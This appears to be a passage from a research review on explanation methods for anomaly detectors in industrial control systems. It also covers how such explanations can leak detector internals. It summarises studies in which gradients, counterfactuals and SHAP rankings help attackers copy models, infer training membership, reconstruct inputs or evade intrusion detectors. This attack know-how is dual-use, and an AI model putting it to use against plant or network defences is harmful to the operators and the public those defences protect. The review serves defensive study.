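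One reason is that the rest of the plant reacts to a manipulation. Controllers respond to a false reading, pumps switch on or off, levels change, and soon many components differ from their expected values. AR and PASAD did especially badly, probably because they model each component separately and so can't distinguish the manipulated component from those reacting to it.

Chance alarms may also have contributed. The study counted a manipulation as detected if any moment within it passed the threshold. For AR and PASAD, one normal moment in 200 passes it, or about three every ten minutes at one reading per second. Some of these detections may therefore have been unrelated to the manipulation, and their explanations could have named the right component only by luck.

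The more elaborate methods did not help at first. The researchers ran the three that did best in a preliminary test (saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA) on the 50 time steps before each detection. These methods had an AvgRank between 0.19 and 0.26, worse than raw error for all three neural networks.

### Timing and on/off actuators

The main problem was the timing of the alarms. If an alarm comes soon after the manipulation begins, most of the 50-step window still contains normal readings, and if it comes much later, the plant's reactions fill the window. Alarms between 50 and 99 steps after the start generally gave the best results, but only 31 of the neural networks' 302 detections fell in that range. LEMNA's AvgRank, where lower is better, was between 0.36 and 0.40 for earlier alarms and between 0.09 and 0.12 for alarms in that range.

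Fung and colleagues then computed explanations from a window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA improved from 0.246 to 0.112 on the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 on the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 on the LSTM, making it the best method on all three. Raw error barely changed. An operator couldn't choose this window during an incident, because the start time is known only from the attack log.

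In the same test, raw error did much worse on anomalies that the detectors had missed, with an AvgRank above 0.33, because the errors had been too small to raise an alarm. LEMNA did about as well on these as on detected anomalies. The researchers therefore suggest running attribution methods on stored plant data, whether or not there was an alarm. This could help operators, but it would also extend explanations to periods without an alarm.

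Waiting after an alarm can make it harder for an operator to find the component where the anomaly started, but it helps them distinguish an attack from other causes. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tests a simulated system that identifies the kind of cause instead of the component. When the alarm first sounded, the system labelled 58% of attacks as equipment faults or environmental effects. Six hours later, it labelled 73% of attacks correctly.

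Accuracy also varied by component type. For windows that began at the start of the manipulation, the neural networks had the following AvgRank ranges.

| Method | Sensors | Actuators with continuous settings | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.15–0.16 | 0.31–0.39 | 0.33–0.36 |
| Saliency map | 0.16–0.20 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.28–0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.15–0.18 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.28–0.33 |
| LEMNA | 0.08–0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25–0.29 |

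All the methods did poorly on valves and pumps that are either on or off. Fung and colleagues think this is because attribution methods treat the two states as points on a continuous scale. They also found that smaller manipulations were harder to attribute.

Since different methods were good at different things, the researchers combined three of them. They scaled the results of raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA and added them together, giving the last two extra weight for actuators. With s for each method's scaled score, the combined score for an actuator is

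$$s = s_{\text{error}} + \beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}} + s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

and for a sensor β is simply 1. The best values of β were between 1.5 and 3.25. The combination beat each individual method at most of the moments tested, including with the timing available to a real operator, and did best when computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

### Newer methods

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) retested LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on an LSTM detector, averaging each explanation over the 50 steps after an alarm. SHAP and LEMNA ranked the right component first only about 6% of the time on SWaT, but about 70% of the time on WADI, where the test used only attacks on single components. LIME never ranked the right component first on either dataset. Accuracy on one plant and set of attacks is therefore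 a poor guide to accuracy on another.

Their own method fits a local formula, as LIME does, but adds a term for each pair of components, so it can represent, for example, a pump and a flow meter that are suspicious only in combination. On SWaT attacks that altered several components, it ranked an altered component first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA, but the detector had caught only eight such attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, the method's average ranking was worse than SHAP's.

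*ShaTS* groups the readings in a window before computing Shapley values and treats each group as a single player. A group can be one component over the whole window, one stage of the plant, or all readings at a single moment. Ordinary SHAP divides responsibility among every reading at every moment in the window, and software then adds up the shares for each component. Grouping first leaves far fewer shares to compute and keeps each component's readings together in their original order.

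Grouping identified the right component in 14 of the 21 SWaT attacks that the detector caught, and the right stage in 19. Ordinary SHAP identified the right component in 6 and the right stage in 8. In one attack on a chemical sensor, grouping assigned that sensor 92% of the responsibility, while SHAP assigned it 18% and spread the rest widely.

However, the detector in this test was a classifier trained on labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, rather than a reconstruction-based detector. The researchers also cut the recording into blocks of 1,000 steps and took training and test data from every block, so the classifier may have trained on other moments of the attacks it was tested on. Both choices could have made the explanations look more accurate than they would be for a new attack.

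A later paper, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026), compared several explanation methods on detectors trained only on normal data. Each method's score was the share of attacked components that it ranked in its top three. With the paper's main detector on SWaT, grouped Shapley values scored 0.393, well above the 0.059 expected from picking three of the 51 components at random. Ordinary SHAP scored 0.055, no better than chance.

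Mishra and colleagues' own method scored 0.537. It addresses a weakness in how SHAP fills in missing readings. Background readings taken from some other moment can create a state that the plant would never be in, such as a strong flow through a closed valve. The detector may react to this impossible combination, and the explanation then blames the wrong component. The new method instead searches the normal data for moments when all the other components behaved much as they do now, and borrows the reading from there. With K such moments, the share for component j is

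$$\hat{\varphi}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(W) - f(W \text{ with } j \text{ taken from moment } k)\bigr]$$

where W is the current window and f the anomaly score. The researchers used K = 3. The method needs queries and a library of normal data, but no parameters. It scored between 0.43 and 0.56 across five detectors. The researchers also applied it to data from a working blast furnace, where experts found that its answers agreed well with known process failures. Even so, on SWaT with the main detector it left almost half of the attacked components out of the top three.

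*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) computes its explanations without using the detector. It builds a separate model of the plant that assigns low "energy" to states consistent with normal operation and high energy to unusual ones. A component's basic score is how steeply the energy changes with that component's reading. On SWaT, the top-ranked component was almost always a true cause once the model included enough variables.

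The researchers compared their method only with GNNExplainer, which finds the parts of a graph neural network's input that matter most to its prediction, and not with LEMNA, grouped Shapley values or conditional attribution. GNNExplainer's top-ranked component was hardly ever a true cause. The paper's two measures of accuracy also diverged as the researchers added variables: the top-ranked component was right more often, but the ranking as a whole got worse. The method needs to be tested against stronger ones before its near-perfect result can support the claim that the problem is solved.

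### What operators wanted

Fung and colleagues also surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, including security engineers and an operations supervisor. All had used rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used detectors based on machine learning. Some complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases", and others said alerts had too little context to trace the cause. They expected explanations to help them see how components relate and decide which tests to run next. Two wanted to combine explanations with other records, such as control system logs.

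Survey participants saw a sample report from SWaT that listed components with their current readings, anomaly scores and alert levels. They then rated possible versions of the report from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The versions differed in how many of 34 components they listed and how often the list would omit the true cause. The table gives average ratings, with omission rates in brackets.

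| Components listed | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 components, which never omits the cause, scored only 2.43. The high error rates are roughly those of ranking by raw error on SWaT, and the medium rates are roughly those of the best combination of methods. So participants would probably have found raw error slightly useful at best, and a list of 20 components from the combination moderately useful.

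The researchers recommend showing 10 to 20 components, but the ratings suggest that participants liked longer lists mainly because they omitted the cause less often. When the omission rate was 10% for both lengths, participants rated a list of five at 4.14 and a list of 20 at 3.14. This evidence is weak because there were few participants and the error rates for each list length were presented side by side. If this interpretation is right, a more accurate method would let operators work from shorter lists, which would also disclose less.

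*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, recommends using interactive pilot projects to demonstrate a model's transparency to operators. Demand for explanations is therefore likely to continue even while their accuracy is limited.

### Wrong about the incident, right about the detector

An explanation can mislead an operator who is looking for a broken valve and still give an attacker accurate information about the detector. Ranking by raw error is the clearest example. With the LSTM, this ranking put the wrong component first for 76% of detected manipulations, but every error it listed was exactly the value the detector had computed.

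The preliminary test by Fung and colleagues nearly measures faithfulness for the other methods. They took normal readings, set the detector's error to zero by using its own prediction as the correct answer, and changed one input, so any error had to come from that change. With the CNN on SWaT, saliency maps and SHAP ranked the changed input 2.6 on average, and LEMNA ranked it 3.8. Raw error ranked it 16.4, because changing one input affects the predictions for many components. Saliency maps and SHAP could thus identify what the model was responding to, although they did poorly at finding the cause of real attacks.

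*ShaTS* may include an example of the same thing. Attackers had manipulated a pump and a level sensor, but the explanation gave 88% of the responsibility to another pump in the same stage as the manipulated one. If the classifier relied on that other pump, the explanation was faithful but the diagnosis was still wrong. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because it compares explanations with the attack log, not with the classifier's internal workings. Evangelatos and colleagues note in discussing GNNExplainer that if a model has learned irrelevant patterns, a faithful explanation will reproduce them.

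An explanation can also identify the right component while revealing nothing about which readings the detector uses. Evangelatos and colleagues' own scores could do this because they come from a model of the plant.

Shapley values can reflect either which sensors the model uses or what information the sensors carry, depending on how the software fills in missing readings. Suppose a model's output is the reading of sensor A, sensor B always moves in step with A, and both normally average 0 but now read 4. The interventional method fills in each missing reading without regard to the others. Sensor A then gets a value of 4 and sensor B gets 0, which correctly shows that the model ignores B. The conditional method fills in values that are plausible given the known readings. Knowing B is then as good as knowing A, so each gets a value of 2. A reader can learn from this explanation that both sensors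 carry the same information, but not which one the model uses.

Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one group recommends the interventional version for almost all uses, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Another group objects that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, so it can give implausibly large shares to closely related inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data.

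Despite its name, the conditional attribution of Mishra and colleagues does not hide which sensors have no effect on the anomaly score. It replaces only one component at a time with a plausible reading, so a component with no effect gets a share of zero.

Diagnostic accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation discloses. A method may describe the detector exactly even if operators find it unhelpful, and a better diagnosis need not describe the detector at all. An explanation that is true to the data is also risky, because it shows how the plant's readings move together, which an attacker who can see only one controller's sensors may not know.

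## Where explanations disclose more than predictions

An accurate description of a detector could help an attacker build a copy of it. Researchers have studied this kind of disclosure since at least 2018, but mostly on models that classify photographs, census records or hospital stays, and with attackers who want the model itself or its training data. The work is still relevant to industrial plants because copying a model is often a first step towards finding inputs that fool it, as Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) note in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*.

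### How much the explanation adds

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that used explanations against models. Thirteen tried to copy a model, nine tried to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and four tried to reconstruct private inputs (one study did two of these). They express marginal leakage as a formula:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

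where M measures the success of attack A, o is the model's prediction, e the explanation, K what the attacker already knows and Q the number of queries. Suppose a copy agrees with the original model on 85% of inputs if the attacker sees only predictions, and on 90% if the attacker sees explanations too. The marginal leakage is then 5 points, provided that both attackers had the same data and the same number of queries. For a measure like a detector's recall, where lower is better for the attacker, the sign is reversed.

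Many studies don't meet that condition. A new attack often combines explanations with a better training method or more queries, and the published gain includes the effect of all of them. Oksuz and colleagues point to a cleaner comparison by Yan and colleagues (2022), who trained copies of image classifiers with and without explanations within one design. Explanations raised the copies' accuracy by at most 1.25 and 1.53 points on two easy image sets, and by at most 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. Predictions alone had probably left little to improve on the easy sets.

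### A hidden model with a revealing output

Oksuz and colleagues also argue that the term "black-box" is incomplete. It describes model knowledge, meaning that the attacker lacks the model's parameters, but it does not specify what the system returns when someone uses it, which they call interface disclosure. Researchers have applied the term to systems that return only a decision, systems that add a counterfactual, and systems that return a full gradient. An attacker can learn much faster from some of these outputs than from others, even though the parameters are secret in every case.

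Explanations disclose more than predictions partly because they contain more data. The table is for a detector that covers SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators and looks back over 50 time steps.

| Output | Content of one report |
|---|---|
| Alarm | At most one bit |
| Anomaly score | One number |
| Error per sensor | 51 numbers |
| Gradient over the window | 2,550 numbers |
| Counterfactual over the window | Up to 2,550 readings and the decision they would have received |

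These counts exaggerate the differences, because readings in a plant move together and many of the numbers nearly repeat one another. The kind of number matters too. A gradient helps someone copy a model because it is computed directly from the model's parameters, as is clearest in a linear model.

### Gradients

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = w_j$$

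The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. If a model computes 2a − b + 0.5c from three readings, its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) whatever the readings are, so a single gradient explanation reveals the whole model. Someone who sees only the model's output needs three suitable queries to work out the same weights, and would need 784 for a model with 784 inputs.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer of simple on-or-off units. Such a network is linear within each region of its input space, so a gradient reveals the exact formula for one region. The paper proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, a number of gradient queries proportional to about h log h is enough to recover a network with h hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. With predictions alone, the number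 of queries has to grow with the number of inputs multiplied by h.

They then copied image classifiers. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

| Model | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| MNIST, convolutional network, to 95% accuracy | 10 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |
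| CIFAR-10, two larger networks, to 75% accuracy | About a tenth as many | – |

The advantage shrank from almost a thousandfold to tenfold as the models became more complex, and even the largest are small by current standards. It also depended on the copy's design. Gradients helped very little when the researchers used one of the two larger architectures to copy the other, but they still gave a tenfold advantage when the roles were reversed.

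Gradients were most valuable to attackers without suitable data. When Milli and colleagues queried the MNIST convolutional network with random noise instead of digits, 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%. *MEGEX* (2021) also studied attackers without data. After 20 million queries, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.3% accuracy with gradients, compared with 80.6% for an existing method without them. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the gradient method in a later version of the work still needed 2.5 million queries to match what the other method achieved with 20 million.

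A plant detector gives away less per gradient than a linear model does, even if its forecasts are linear. Its anomaly score averages the squared errors of n sensors, so the gradient with respect to an earlier reading x is

$$\frac{\partial \varepsilon}{\partial x} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}$$

where r is the current reading of each sensor and v its expected value. The last term is the model's weight for predicting sensor i from x. Each number in the gradient therefore blends up to 51 weights, in proportions that change with the errors at that moment. The saliency maps described earlier also multiply the gradient by the reading, but this hides very little. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) point out in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that releasing the product is equivalent to releasing the gradient if the attacker knows the input.

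Explanation software often processes gradients further to make them easier to read, but this does not always reduce what they disclose to an attacker. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, even with SmoothGrad tuned to produce the clearest pictures. In the later version of *MEGEX*, SmoothGrad and a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input helped the attacker on two simpler sets of images but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

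### Counterfactuals

A query that returns a counterfactual gives the attacker two examples, one on each side of the model's decision boundary, whereas a query that returns only a prediction gives one.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested how much this helps with three small neural networks, which predicted income (the Adult dataset), reoffending (COMPAS) and credit card default (Default Credit) from 8 to 23 facts about each person. The table shows how often the copy and the original made the same prediction on new records.

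| Data | With counterfactuals, 250 queries | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 90–91% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 98% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The copies trained only on predictions were suspiciously weak, so the results are less decisive than they look. Their accuracy was 76% on Adult and 78% on Default Credit. A model that always gave the more common answer would do about as well, because about 76% of people in Adult earn no more than $50,000 and about 78% of those in Default Credit don't default. Counterfactuals avoid this problem, as the paper notes, because they supply equal numbers of examples from both sides. But an attacker with thousands of predictions could also give the rarer answer more weight in training. Some of the gap may therefore come from the balance of the examples, and the rest from what counterfactuals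 reveal about the location of the boundary.

Other comparisons in the study are less open to this objection because counterfactuals were always available and only the attacker's prior knowledge varied. With 1,000 queries on Adult, agreement was 94–95% if the attacker had records like those in the training data and about 93% if the attacker knew only the separate distribution of each attribute. It fell to 84–86% if the attacker had to make up records at random. Knowing the model's architecture made no significant difference. This matches the results from the water systems, where attackers who knew the plant's normal behaviour often had little need to know which model was monitoring it.

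Counterfactuals can fully disclose some simple models. Oksuz and colleagues describe work by Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), who recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals that were as close as possible to the original input. Similar results exist for linear classifiers. These proofs rely on the models' simple structure and on exact explanations, so they don't extend to a neural-network detector whose software searches for a counterfactual that is close enough but not necessarily the closest.

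### Feature importance

The shares that LIME and SHAP assign to each input are less directly related to a model's parameters than gradients are. Someone copying a model would mainly use these shares to see which inputs are worth exploring. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) tested this in *AUTOLYCUS* on six tabular datasets, with an attacker who knew the type of model, the range of each input and a few example records.

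On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, 10 queries with explanations produced a copy of a decision tree that agreed with the original on every test record. An earlier method without explanations needed 246. On Adult, 1,000 queries with explanations gave 94% agreement with a decision tree, while the earlier method took 18,323 queries and got full agreement. The saving was modest for a logistic regression model on Adult, where 1,000 queries with explanations gave 99.8% agreement and the earlier method needed 1,485 for an exact copy.

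These figures compare whole attacks, so they don't isolate what LIME or SHAP contributed. Some of the earlier methods also aimed to reproduce the model exactly, which is a harder task. The same three researchers report in their later review that explanations of individual pixels gave too little information to help against image classifiers, and that complex trees required larger and more varied sets of example records.

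Some plant detectors, such as GDN, are graph neural networks. In a 2025 study of graph neural networks that classify molecules, Oksuz and colleagues reported that explanations highlighting the important parts of each molecule raised a copied model's agreement with the original by 11.59 points over a prediction-only method. The gain varied with the network's architecture and the explanation method.

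### Whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a model was trained on a particular record. It matters most where records are personal, since membership in a hospital's dataset can reveal that someone was a patient. Explanations can help an attacker because training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. The model's output therefore changes slowly around those records, and gradients there are often smaller than around other records.

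Shokri and colleagues tested this on six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Gradients revealed membership on a dataset of shopping histories, which had 600 features, and on a dataset of hospital stays, which had 6,170. They were ineffective on two image datasets, where gradients vary greatly between images. On Adult and a second, smaller hospital dataset, no source of information worked better than guessing. SmoothGrad explanations didn't work better than guessing either.

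Even where gradients worked, attackers who combined explanations with the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise, did no better than those who used the loss alone. This matters for plants because developers commonly train reconstruction-based detectors to minimise squared error, then use that error as the anomaly score. Anyone who sees the score of such a detector already has the loss.

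The number of inputs also mattered. In artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradients and membership with up to about 100 features, but a clear link with between 1,000 and 10,000. A plant can fall in either range depending on how its inputs are counted. SWaT, for example, has 51 components at any moment but 2,550 readings in a 50-step window. Successive readings are so similar that 51 may be the more relevant count, but no one has tested this.

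Poor generalisation seems to matter more than any particular explanation method. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, identifies overfitting as a main cause of successful membership inference. A model overfits when it learns its training records too closely and does worse on new ones. The Adult model did not overfit, with 85% accuracy on both training and test records, but the image models were between 40 and 68 points less accurate on test records than on training records.

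Counterfactuals offer a more direct signal, the distance from a record to its counterfactual. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) explains that if training has pushed the boundary away from members of the training set, their counterfactuals should be further away. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) reports significant leakage across a range of methods for generating counterfactuals. But on one of its more favourable combinations of data and method, the attack identified 5.13% of members while wrongly naming 1% of non-members (guessing would identify 1% of members), and several other combinations stayed close to chance, as Oksuz and colleagues note.

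*Explanations Leak* (2026) provides the result closest to plant data, from a test on EEG recordings, which are sensor readings of the brain's electrical activity. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%. The increase is large, but it is a single result for one kind of signal.

### How much of a gain came from the explanation

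*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a better way to use explanations because the earlier attacks had found so little. Its attack altered the parts of an image that an explanation marked as important or unimportant, and recorded how the classifier's confidence changed. The changes differed between images in the classifier's training data (members) and other images (non-members). The researchers measured the share of members the attack identified when it mistook 0.1% of non-members for members.

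A second version of the attack used no explanations and instead altered segments of similar colour or texture. The table compares both versions with earlier attacks that used only the model's predictions. The last column gives the range over seven explanation methods.

| Image data | Best earlier attack | New attack, no explanations | New attack with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 4.3–5.2% |
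| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0–1.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.8–2.2% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.6–1.4% |

On CIFAR-100 the new attack was about ten times as successful as the old ones, and most of the improvement remained without explanations. Explanations accounted for between 0.4 and 1.3 of the 3.8 to 4.7 points gained, or roughly a tenth to a quarter. On CINIC-10 the new procedure produced a gain only with explanations. Because their share of the gain varied this much, readers can't assume a fixed share in other studies that didn't test their attacks without explanations.

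The answer also depends on the measure. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC was 0.935 without explanations and between 0.932 and 0.940 with them, which is no real difference. The explanations helped the attack classify a few records with certainty but hardly changed its performance on the rest.

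Two further results from the same study fit what is known about plants. When Liu and colleagues took explanations from a surrogate model instead of the real one, the attack identified only 2.2–3.7% of members on CIFAR-100, less than with no explanations, so an inaccurate description of a model can be worse for an attacker than none. They also combined their method with an established attack that relies on many surrogates. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of members identified from 1.1% to 2.6% for an attacker with 16 surrogates, but only from 7.2% to 8.3% for an attacker with 256. Both gains come from the new procedure as well as the explanations, but they suggest that well-equipped attackers have relatively less to gain.

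SmoothGrad was the most useful of the seven explanation methods on CIFAR-100, although attacks using it had done no better than guessing in the experiments by Shokri and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measures, but the reversal is a reason for caution about all the near-chance results. They show only that particular attacks failed, and a later attack may use the same explanation more effectively.

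### Readings that an explanation gives away

An explanation can also disclose the input it explains. Take a linear model and compute SHAP by the interventional method described earlier. Each sensor's share is then its weight multiplied by how far its reading is from the background average:

$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Someone who knows the weights and the averages can calculate the input. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that exact Shapley values allow perfect reconstruction of the input for linear regression, as Oksuz and colleagues explain. For more complex models, the reconstruction is only approximate. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) demonstrated reconstruction on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and recovered important inputs more reliably than unimportant ones.

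This could help an attacker who can see only one controller's sensors, but such an attacker may not need to calculate the other readings. The sample report that Fung and colleagues showed to practitioners listed each component's current reading.

### What carries over to a plant

None of these studies measured evasion, and Oksuz and colleagues deliberately left it out of their review. A perfect copy of a detector would at most turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one, so the gaps in recall reported earlier between those two attackers limit how much the copy could help.

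High agreement between a copy and the original would also mean less in a plant than it does for income or credit data. Only 5.78% of the WADI test data is anomalous, so a copy that never raised an alarm would agree with a perfect detector 94% of the time and be useless for evading it. Oksuz and colleagues note a related problem: a copy of a decision tree can agree with the original on typical inputs and still miss branches that those inputs never reach. Evasion depends on how a detector treats unusual readings, and agreement on typical data is least informative about those.

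Nearly all the evidence comes from tabular data and images, and the review finds little mature work on sequential data. Most of the models are classifiers trained on labelled examples of every class. The replay results suggest that, with a reconstruction-based detector, a recording of normal operation may already give an attacker much of what they would otherwise try to extract from explanations.

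Finally, these attackers could usually submit inputs up to a query limit and get an explanation for each. At one reading per second, the 20 million queries in *MEGEX* would take 231 days. The 250 queries that Aïvodji and colleagues used would take about four minutes, and their attacker didn't need to adapt later queries to earlier answers. But detectors in plants usually issue explanations only with alarms. A detector that raises one false alarm every three hours, the rate Koistinen and colleagues accept, would take about a month to produce 250 explanations, none of them for readings the attacker had chosen.

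## Experiments that used explanations to evade detectors

A few studies have tested directly whether explanations help attackers evade detectors. Most of them attack network intrusion detectors, which label network traffic as normal or malicious. That task is much closer to detecting anomalies in a plant than classifying photographs or credit records is, and one of the studies uses industrial traffic. The reported evasion rates are high, often above 90%. In most of the experiments, however, the attacker computed the explanations from the detector or from a surrogate model, so the results don't show what a defender's own explanations would reveal.

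### Choosing one value out of sixty

In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on InSDN, a public dataset of traffic from a virtual test network. The detector labels each connection benign or malicious using six features from each of its first ten packets, 60 values in all. Its F1 score before any evasion was 99.96%.

The researchers computed SHAP values for 100 malicious connections that the detector had caught, and used the medians to rank the 60 values by importance. They then tested the ranking on 100 other malicious connections. Changing only the top-ranked value evaded detection in 94 cases. In the other six, changing the second- or third-ranked value instead also failed.

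For comparison, an attacker who could try up to three values picked at random succeeded 54% of the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether this attacker was tested on the connections used for the ranking or on the new ones. The 40-point gap is far too large to be chance with samples of 100, but it comes from a single detector and dataset.

The ranking came from old attacks but still worked on new ones. An explanation of a past alarm can therefore stay useful to an attacker, at least when the detector depends heavily on a few inputs. This detector did, since a single type of feature accounted for more than 40% of the total importance in every category of attack.

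Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, used explanations to decide how to alter attack traffic on a real network rather than in recorded data. They checked that the attacks still worked and found that the altered traffic completely evaded the detector. In a 2025 follow-up, the group used an explanation method that needs only the detector's inputs and scores, not its parameters. Evasion rates were still between 95.7% and 100% for two kinds of attack and two detectors. The group did not test an attacker without explanations in the follow-up, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations contributed to these rates. The group also acknowledges that real attackers often can't see a detector's scores.

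*A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Chung and Han, 2026) compares an attack that changes only the features SHAP ranks as most influential with standard attacks that can change every feature, using X-IIoTID, a dataset of traffic from industrial devices. The paper describes the SHAP-guided attack's success rates as "competitive", which suggests that the explanations did not make evasion much more likely. They did help conceal the attack, which changed fewer features and produced a lower reconstruction error in an autoencoder. That could matter against plant detectors, many of which rely on reconstruction error, but this autoencoder was applied to network traffic rather than physical measurements such as tank levels.

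### Random guessing is a weak comparison

Mangiacapre and colleagues ran a neural-network version of SHAP on the detector itself. An attacker who can do that already has the model and doesn't need the defender's explanations. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish explanations that the target releases from those that the attacker derives, because switching off the explanation display stops only the first kind. The 94% result came from explanations the attacker derived, so it shows that knowing the important features helps, but not that an operator's screen would have revealed them.

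The random attacker also made poor use of feedback. It learned whether each attempt had succeeded but started afresh with every connection, even if the same value had worked many times before. Mangiacapre and colleagues note that the random attempts succeeded on much the same features that SHAP had ranked highest. An attacker who recorded the detector's decisions could have found many of those features without any explanation.

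The limit of three attempts also mattered. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 54% success rate after three attempts would imply about 23% per attempt, and about 92% after ten. The real chances varied widely between features, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that much of the explanation's benefit came from reducing the number of attempts needed.

The marginal leakage is the difference between 94% and the success rate of an attacker who makes good use of the detector's decisions alone. That attacker should do at least as well as the random attacker, so the leakage in this experiment was probably no more than 40 percentage points and could have been close to zero.

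*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) made a fairer comparison by running the same evasion strategy with and without explanations. Explanations reduced the accuracy of the classifiers under attack by a further 13.4% on average. On one dataset, accuracy fell to zero for four of the five models. The paper attributes this mostly to the data, because every feature was either present or absent and could be reversed with a single change.

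### Attackers who get no feedback

In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector and doesn't know what kind of model it is, but has some of its training data and knows some of its features. The attacker uses these to build surrogate models, finds the features that most affect their output, and hopes that changes which fool the surrogates will also fool the real detector.

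The attack succeeded about 70% of the time on average, roughly 30 percentage points more than earlier methods. One of the ten detectors tested was KitNET, which, like many plant detectors, uses autoencoders and reconstruction error. On one set of traffic, the attack evaded KitNET 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the best earlier method.

Zhang and colleagues also found that selecting features by their importance and sensitivity raised success by about 30% on average when the surrogate combined several models. When the surrogate was a single neural network, selection made little difference against ordinary classifiers but helped considerably against KitNET and another anomaly detector. The attacker got this benefit without seeing anything from the defender, so a leaked explanation would have helped only by correcting the surrogate's errors.

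Another test suggests that explanations might also help attackers by naming some of the features a detector uses as inputs. Attackers who knew only 20% of a detector's features succeeded between 47% and 78% of the time, depending on the detector, while those who knew all of them succeeded at least 96% of the time. These features may be less secret in a plant, where a process detector's inputs are mostly sensors and actuators that already appear on the operators' screens.

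The study also indicates that knowing the important features is most valuable when those features are easy to exploit. Evasion became steadily harder as the researchers removed such features, and it almost stopped working once all of them were gone. Yet a detector trained on only those features was still highly accurate. A detector can therefore be highly accurate in ordinary tests while depending on a few inputs that an explanation would expose.

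### Explanations released by the target

In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) compared two attackers against a large classifier of photographs. Both could submit the same number of queries, but only one received explanations along with the answers. The intrusion studies lack this comparison.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a reference input.

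| What the classifier returned | Queries | No explanation | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1,000 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Probabilities | 8,000 | 20.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Label only | 1,000 | 1.7% | 23.8% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Label only | 8,000 | 18.6% | 76.3% | 98.3% | 100% |

The probability tests and the label-only tests defined success differently, so their figures can't be compared. The table also gives the best result from three ways of using each explanation, which slightly favours explanations. Even so, the effect is very large. Attacks using plain gradients achieved far more with 1,000 queries than attacks without them did with 8,000.

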